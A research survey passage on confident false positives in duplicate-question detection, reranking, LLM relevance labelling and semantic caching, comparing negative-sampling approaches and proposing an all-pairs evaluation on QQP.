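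Filtering by score discards non-matches that score almost as high as the true match, because they are probable matches. But these confident false positives are errors that training should correct. If the filtering model rates the glacier-cave sentence nearly as high as a real answer about limestone, the pair never enters the training data.

The risk of discarding useful negatives when filtering by a model's scores depends on the model. Among the nearby QQP pairs that Mussmann and colleagues checked by hand, most of the cross-encoder's apparent errors were real, while most of the actively trained bi-encoder's were unmarked duplicates. Filtering by the cross-encoder's scores would therefore have removed mostly useful negatives, while filtering by the bi-encoder's would have removed mostly duplicates. Using a separate teacher to filter avoids the problem only if the teacher does not make the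 same mistakes as the model being trained.

### How far the two views conflict

The two groups' results are compatible. Mussmann and colleagues say that generalisation is achievable when a model can select pairs for labelling from the same source as the test pairs, but that generalisation to a new domain "may be statistically impossible". GAPX addresses the case where nobody can collect labels from the new domain. On QQP, its positive model trails RoBERTa by 19 points, which shows how much is lost by ignoring negatives of the right kind.

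Testing a QQP model on all pairs falls between these cases. The matches are of the same kind as in training, but nearly all the non-matches are new. Zhou and colleagues designed their method for this situation, but their test sets are all curated, with roughly comparable numbers of matches and non-matches. An F1 score on such data is a poor measure of errors that occur at a rate of one in 35,000.

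GAPX's scoring formula also suggests how to combine the two approaches. If two questions are unrelated, the first says nothing about the second, so P(s₂ | s₁, no match) is simply P(s₂), the probability of the second question by itself. A language model trained on single questions can estimate this without any labelled negatives. The score becomes

S = log P(s₂ | s₁, match) − log P(s₂)

With one match in 190,000 pairs, the term that Zhou and colleagues left out is about −12.2. A match would then be more likely than not only if the second question were over 190,000 times more likely as a paraphrase of the first than on its own. Averaging the score over the number of words, as GAPX does, would mean it no longer corresponds to this probability.

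Neither group tried this score, which would be too high for some similar questions with different meanings. "What does not make you sad about India?" is far more likely after "What makes you sad about India?" than by itself, so the pair would score high. The formula handles unrelated pairs without labels, but rejecting similar ones still requires labelled near misses like Quora's.

### An experiment to compare them

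A fair comparison would use Mussmann and colleagues' split of the QQP questions and give every method the same matching pairs. A cross-encoder, a bi-encoder and the GAPX generators could all start from the same BART model, so that differences in pretraining would not affect the result. Each except the positive generator would train on Quora's negatives, on actively chosen ones, and on mixtures with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% random pairs, with the total number of negatives held constant. The positive generator would be trained only once, because it learns only from the matching pairs.

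The models would then score four test sets: Quora's labelled pairs, PAWS, all pairs of QQP test questions, and all pairs of questions from a different forum, such as one on Stack Exchange. For QQP, the existing sampling method needs about 23 million scores per model instead of 8.5 billion. People would have to check the highest-scoring errors for unmarked duplicates. Neither C nor any other threshold should be tuned on the test data.

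If the positive generator made fewer errors on all QQP pairs than a cross-encoder trained with random negatives, depending less on negatives would be the better remedy even within one source. If the cross-encoder made fewer errors on QQP but more on the other forum, each group would be right about its own setting. If a cross-encoder trained with mixed negatives made fewer errors on both, that would suggest the problem with negatives is how people have chosen them so far.

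The nearest recent work, *Loci Similes* (2026), tests whether models can find passages in Latin literature in which one author quotes or alludes to another. Its cross-encoders score every query against every source passage in a test fold, about 159,000 pairs, of which 0.18% are true references. The best precision was 77% for direct quotations but only 9% for allusions. The non-matching passages come from the same works as the matching ones, and some may be references that scholars have not recorded. The study varies the number of negatives per match in training from one to ten but does not compare classifiers with a model trained on matches alone.

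## Whether current rerankers and language models still make these errors

Rerankers available in 2024 still ranked some unrelated documents near the top when scoring thousands of candidates. A language model that ranked the candidates as a list did better, though it had fewer candidates to rank. Stronger language models also seem less likely to be misled by text that repeats the words of a query, but small ones still make this mistake, often with near certainty. None of the studies cited here runs a current model on all pairs of questions, so they do not show whether the 2020 result still holds.

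### Rerankers with thousands of candidates

Search systems often give a reranker about 100 candidates. In *Drowning in Documents*, Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) gave five rerankers up to 5,000 candidates. Two were open cross-encoders from Jina and BGE, and three were commercial models from Cohere and Voyage, whose exact design is not public. The candidates came from BM25, the word-matching formula, or from one of two commercial bi-encoders. The tests used eight datasets, three built from company documents, with at most 10,000 documents in each collection.

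Reranking fewer than 100 candidates usually improved recall in the top ten, the share of relevant documents that end up in the first ten places. Beyond 100 candidates, recall often fell steeply, in many cases below that of the bi-encoder alone. The rerankers were also frequently worse than the bi-encoders when both scored every document in the collection. On company data with candidates from BM25, however, reranking more candidates kept improving recall. But the bi-encoders were nearly twice as effective as BM25 on these datasets, so reranking a few of the bi-encoders' results would have been better.

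Even a low error rate can cause such a decline. A relevant document drops out of the top ten once ten others score higher. With 5,000 candidates, this happens if the reranker wrongly places one in 500 of them above it. At the same rate, a set of 100 candidates would contain only 0.2 such errors on average.

Jacob and colleagues suggest that rerankers see too few negatives in training, which is close to the explanation Mussmann and colleagues gave in 2020. They cite one team that trained its bi-encoder with 16,384 random negatives and its reranker with four. In a footnote, they describe a biology dataset whose collection they had cut to 10,000 documents by keeping the relevant ones and drawing the rest at random. This seemed to help the first search more than the reranker, so they suggest that rerankers may handle hard negatives better than random ones. The footnote covers only one dataset,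 and they did not retrain any reranker to test the idea.

They offer another explanation, that reranking works mainly by combining two models with different strengths. The first search removes the unrelated documents and the reranker orders the similar ones. With 5,000 candidates from a collection of at most 10,000, the first search removes far fewer documents, so the reranker has to reject unrelated ones itself, which it had little training to do.

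### The exercise trial and the dishwasher

Jacob and colleagues published three examples, all from SciFact, a dataset in which the queries are scientific claims and the documents are paper abstracts. In one, the query is the claim that a certain compound binds differently to two related human proteins. The bi-encoder ranked the correct paper first and a trial of an exercise programme for older people about 3,650th. The BGE reranker moved the trial up to third and the correct paper down to 35th. The claim and the trial share no subject beyond biomedicine, so this is the closest recent parallel to the unrelated questions of 2020.

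In another example, the claim is about blood lactate in Gabonese children with a rare syndrome. Cohere's reranker ranked a text about a sink with a built-in dishwasher above the paper labeled correct, which came 34th. The example is unclear, though, because the dishwasher text carries the title of a paper on a mouse model of bone marrow cancer. The record probably combines two documents by mistake, and the medical title may have raised its score. The paper labeled correct is also a poor match, because the children in it have malaria.

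The third claim is that many human proteins undergo a chemical change called lysine acetylation. A Voyage reranker raised a comment on chromosome separation from about 3,340th place to sixth and lowered the correct paper from second to 40th. Both documents are at least about cell biology. The top-ranked document was a review of lysine acetylation that seems to support the claim, but the dataset counts it as a non-match. Some apparent errors in these rankings are therefore missing labels, like the unmarked duplicates in QQP.

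The examples cannot show how common such errors are, because Jacob and colleagues looked for them among queries for which recall was lower with 5,000 candidates than with 100. They also report only ranks, not scores. In the original abstract, they wrote that rerankers frequently give high scores to documents with no overlap in words or meaning. They dropped this claim from the revised abstract of July 2025 and wrote only that the benefit of more candidates gradually declines and can turn into a loss.

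### Ranking candidates as a list

All five rerankers score each document separately. Jacob and colleagues also tested a language model, GPT-4o mini, by asking it to rank 20 documents at a time. They started with the 20 lowest-ranked candidates and moved up ten places at each step, so the top ten of each group were ranked again with the next ten candidates. Recall was higher than with the cross-encoders and held up better as the number of candidates grew to 1,000, the most they tried with this method.

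The procedure itself protects against isolated errors. A document that starts last among 1,000 candidates reaches the top ten only if the model ranks it in the upper half of each of the 99 groups, whereas a cross-encoder can put it there with a single mistaken score. The program also kept the original order whenever it could not read the model's answer, which happened in about 10% of calls with 1,000 candidates and in up to 19% on a finance dataset. Almost all of these failures occurred when the model found none of the 20 documents relevant, so the unrelated documents in those groups did not move. The result does not show that GPT-4o mini would reject unrelated documents if it had to score them one by one.

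Longer lists can also reduce answer quality. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) tests a reranker that reads all its candidates together and measures the quality of the answers a research assistant then produces. Quality generally rose with more documents, but it levelled off and could fall beyond 30 documents on one dataset and 40 on another. The paper suggests this happens because the input becomes too long.

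List ranking can also depend on the first search putting the candidates in a good order. In *Decision Models as Rerankers*, Gruber (2026) tested decision models, which appeared in September 2026 and return probabilities instead of text. In one setup, the model receives all 100 candidates and a multiple-choice question about which is the most relevant. When Gruber shuffled the candidates on SciFact, one model's score for the order of its top ten fell from 0.525 to 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another model's score fell by 0.130, its successor's fell by 0.049, and the score of Google's Gemini Decision 1 barely changed.

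A multiple-choice question is also a poor way to find out whether any candidate matches the query. The probabilities of the options add up to 1, so one of them can get a high probability even if all 100 candidates are unrelated to the query. This doesn't matter if a system only has to rank the candidates, but a system that merges duplicate questions has to detect when there is no match.

### Shared words in rerankers

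The exercise trial shares almost no words with its query. Other studies find the opposite problem, in which rerankers depend too much on shared words. *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares six rerankers with BM25 on three datasets. The table shows results for two of the datasets. NQ has real search questions and Wikipedia passages, and DRUID has claims from fact-checkers and evidence from the web. "Correct" is the share of queries for which the top passage is relevant, and "agrees with BM25" is the same measure with BM25's scores in place of the human labels.

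| Reranker | NQ: correct | NQ: agrees with BM25 | DRUID: correct | DRUID: agrees with BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 46% | – | 66% | – |
| Jina turbo | 56% | 48% | 69% | 89% |
| Jina base | 68% | 53% | 65% | 85% |
| Cohere | 65% | 52% | 68% | 89% |
| BGE | 68% | 51% | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 46% | 72% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 45% | 73% | 83% |

On DRUID, every reranker agreed with BM25 more often than with the human labels, and none was much more accurate than BM25. Part of this agreement is due to chance, because DRUID has only a few passages per claim. A prompt written for fact-checking raised GPT-4o's accuracy on DRUID to 83% and lowered its agreement with BM25 to 78%.

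To explain the errors, Hagström and colleagues calculated for each query

D = (highest BM25 score of a relevant passage) − (highest BM25 score of an irrelevant one)

The rerankers made most of their mistakes when D was low. In these cases, a reranker can wrongly reject a relevant passage because it shares few words with the query, or wrongly favour an irrelevant passage because it shares many. D alone does not distinguish the two, since it is −4 both when the scores are 2 and 6 and when they are 10 and 14. Hagström and colleagues found both kinds of mistake among the queries with low D, but their main conclusion is that rerankers struggle to recognise relevant passages that share few words with the query.

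Only the wrongly favoured passages resemble confident false positives, and only partly. One of these passages may have a low score and still rank first because the reranker scored the relevant passage even lower. Most passages in these datasets are also on the right topic.

*Relevant for the Right Reasons?* (Mao, Plank and Litschko, 2025) tested whether models favour irrelevant passages that repeat words of the query. The researchers had GPT-5 write 200 examples, each pairing such a passage with a relevant one that does not repeat the query's words. They then asked versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, which passage was better. The unmodified model made no mistakes. After fine-tuning on English search data, it chose the irrelevant passage in 62 cases. When the researchers rewrote these passages without the shared words, the model corrected half of its choices, so shared words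 explain about 31 of the errors.

The model evidently learned this tendency from the search data, much as BERT learned from QQP to rely on shared words. Fine-tuning still raised the model's score for ranking English passages from 51 to 72 out of 100. Mao and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions on data in which they had replaced many words with translations, so that queries and passages had fewer words in common. These versions made 20 and 11 errors on the 200 examples and scored about 71 for ranking English passages. The examples are artificial, and the researchers think the fine-tuned models may have done worse partly because the texts differed from their training data.

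### Very irrelevant candidates and unfamiliar subjects

Feng, Lei and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing unrelated pairs in *LRanker*. They trained models to pick the right passage for a search query from a pool of 24,697, then tested them on a pool of about 44,500 items that also included films, toys and other products. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the correct passage's rank), multiplied by 100.

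| Model | Original pool | Mixed pool | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.28 | 24.87 | −5.4% |
| Multilingual-E5, a bi-encoder | 46.49 | 41.35 | −11.1% |
| BGE reranker | 47.74 | 43.98 | −7.9% |
| RankLLaMA, a language-model reranker | 48.83 | 44.04 | −9.8% |
| LRanker | 49.28 | 46.40 | −5.8% |

Some of the added items must have ranked above correct passages, although most should have been easy to reject. This weakness was not specific to rerankers, because the bi-encoder's results fell more than either reranker's, and even BM25's fell. Feng and colleagues write that all the models they compared used the same precomputed vectors for the candidates. A cross-encoder normally reads the candidate's text, so it is unclear whether the two rerankers worked as they usually do. The figures describe only rank, and a toy that outranks the correct passage may still score low enough for a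 strict threshold to exclude it.

In *SciRet*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report that a small cross-encoder trained on web searches lowered precision on papers about COVID-19. In a collection of 1,000 papers, the share of relevant results in the top five fell from 60% to 40%. However, a document counted as relevant if the first search had ranked it in the top three. The first search's 60% was therefore the highest possible score, and reranking could only match or lower it. The result shows that the cross-encoder disagreed with the first search on 15 questions, but not which of them was right.

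### Language models as relevance labellers

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of human assessors to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on passages that search systems had returned. Human judges considered 33% of the passages relevant. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 labelled 53% as relevant and Cohere's Command-R+ 84%, while GPT-4o was close to the human figure at 32%. The passages that models wrongly accepted contained more of the query's words than those they correctly rejected. For GPT-4, the figures were 80% and 69%.

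To test whether the query's words themselves caused the errors, Alaofi and colleagues generated passages of 100 random words and inserted the query at a random point. GPT-4 with the simple prompt gave about 26% of these passages the highest label, "perfectly relevant". It made fewer such errors with more detailed prompts, or when the query's words were scattered through the passage. GPT-4o made few such errors on the random passages.

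All the models had more trouble when the researchers inserted queries into real passages that both the model and the human judges had rejected. GPT-4 usually raised its label for these only to "related", which is a milder error. These passages were also not as unrelated as the random ones, because they had come up in a search for the same kind of query.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, repeated the test with four small open models and separated the effect of shared words from that of meaning. They added one sentence to the start of an irrelevant passage. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence gave the answer without using "goldfish" or "grow", another only mentioned those words as examples of words in a text, and a third was just the query. The answer should have made the passage relevant, but most models raised their labels only part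 of the way. Mentioning the words raised Gemma-3-4B's labels about as much as answering the question did, and adding the query made it label most of the passages perfectly relevant. Qwen-3-8B mostly kept the lowest label when the words were only mentioned, and it was fairly robust to the added query.

Yu and colleagues also recorded the probability that each model gave to its own label. On one set of ordinary search results, Gemma's average was 0.987 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.989 when it did so wrongly. The other models' two averages differed by at most four percentage points. A stricter threshold on this probability would therefore be unlikely to remove many of the errors without also losing correct labels. These errors are confident false positives, though the passages were all search results.

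Letting a reranker reason before it answers can make its scores more extreme. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) compares two rerankers built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The standard one scored 19.7% of passages above 0.9 and 11.4% between 0.1 and 0.9. The one that first wrote out its reasoning scored 29.0% above 0.9 and almost none between 0.1 and 0.9. It scored partly relevant passages as certain matches, so its scores are less useful for telling them apart from full answers.

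Some high-scoring passages look like errors only because no assessor has judged them, and benchmarks normally count unjudged passages as irrelevant. *Rank1* (2025), which introduces another reranker that reasons before answering, checked the unjudged passages among the top ten results. Of these, 86.8% were relevant for its 14-billion-parameter version and 70.6% for an older reranker.

### False matches in semantic caches

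Semantic caches reuse a language model's stored answers by searching all the stored questions for a duplicate of each new one. This is close to the task for which Quora released QQP. *MemBoost* (2026) points out that a missed match only wastes computing time, whereas a false match gives the user the answer to another question.

Even a low error rate per pair can produce frequent false matches in a large cache. The best bi-encoder in the 2020 test wrongly accepted one pair in 1.5 million, according to the available labels. At that rate, a cache that compares each new question with 100,000 stored ones would produce about one false match for every 15 new questions.

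GPTCache, an open-source system, is the baseline in several studies. *MeanCache* (2024) tests it on follow-up requests such as "Change the color to red", whose meaning depends on the conversation. On requests that should have matched nothing in the cache, GPTCache returned 54 wrong answers. MeanCache, which also compares the earlier turns of the conversation, returned three. In *InstCache* (2024), a language model checked the pairs that GPTCache had matched and judged that some needed different answers.

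*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports the most extreme result. On shopping instructions that follow one pattern but name different items, every match GPTCache made was wrong, because it returned the answer for another item. The paper's system, GenCache, learns a small program that builds a new answer from the parts that vary. It answered over 97% of the instructions from the cache, with about 2% of its answers wrong. When the verbs also varied, it answered 84% from the cache and made more errors.

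These failures support the idea that shared phrasing can produce a match even when the subjects differ, as may have happened with the two "How do I" questions from QQP. But the shopping instructions are far more alike than those questions were. According to *Similarity Is Not Validity*, the similarity scores of valid and invalid matches can overlap, so a threshold alone cannot reliably separate them. Some newer caches therefore also check each match by comparing the new question with the stored answer, which takes extra computation.

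### The missing test on all pairs

The newest models in these studies are those Gruber tested in late 2026. In one version of the test, the model answers yes or no to whether a single passage is relevant and returns the probability of "yes", so it acts as a sentence-pair classifier. The best of these models ranked search results as well as the best commercial rerankers, averaged over six groups of test sets. On the standard benchmarks, however, the candidates were the 100 passages that BM25 ranked highest. Nearly all of these share words with the query, so the results provide little evidence about unrelated text.

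Good results on such candidates do not rule out the errors seen in 2020, since the models of that time also did well on curated pairs. Current models may make fewer of these errors, because they train on far more text and the unmodified Llama model made none of the word-matching errors that its fine-tuned version made. But an error rate of one in 35,000 was enough to ruin precision on QQP, and a test with 100 candidates per query and a few thousand queries has too few unrelated pairs to detect errors that rare.

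Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. At the prices Gruber gives for one of the best models, a million yes-or-no judgements on short passages cost about $4. The sampling method from 2020 needs about 23 million scores for QQP, which would cost roughly $90. Scoring all 8.5 billion pairs would cost about $34,000. Both figures should be lower in practice, because Quora's questions are shorter than the passages used to calculate these prices.

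The labels would be harder to deal with, because people would again have to check a sample of the apparent errors for unmarked duplicates. QQP has been public since 2017, so language models may also have seen its labelled pairs in training. That would affect the all-pairs test less than the usual benchmark, because Quora never labelled the vast majority of the pairs in the all-pairs test.
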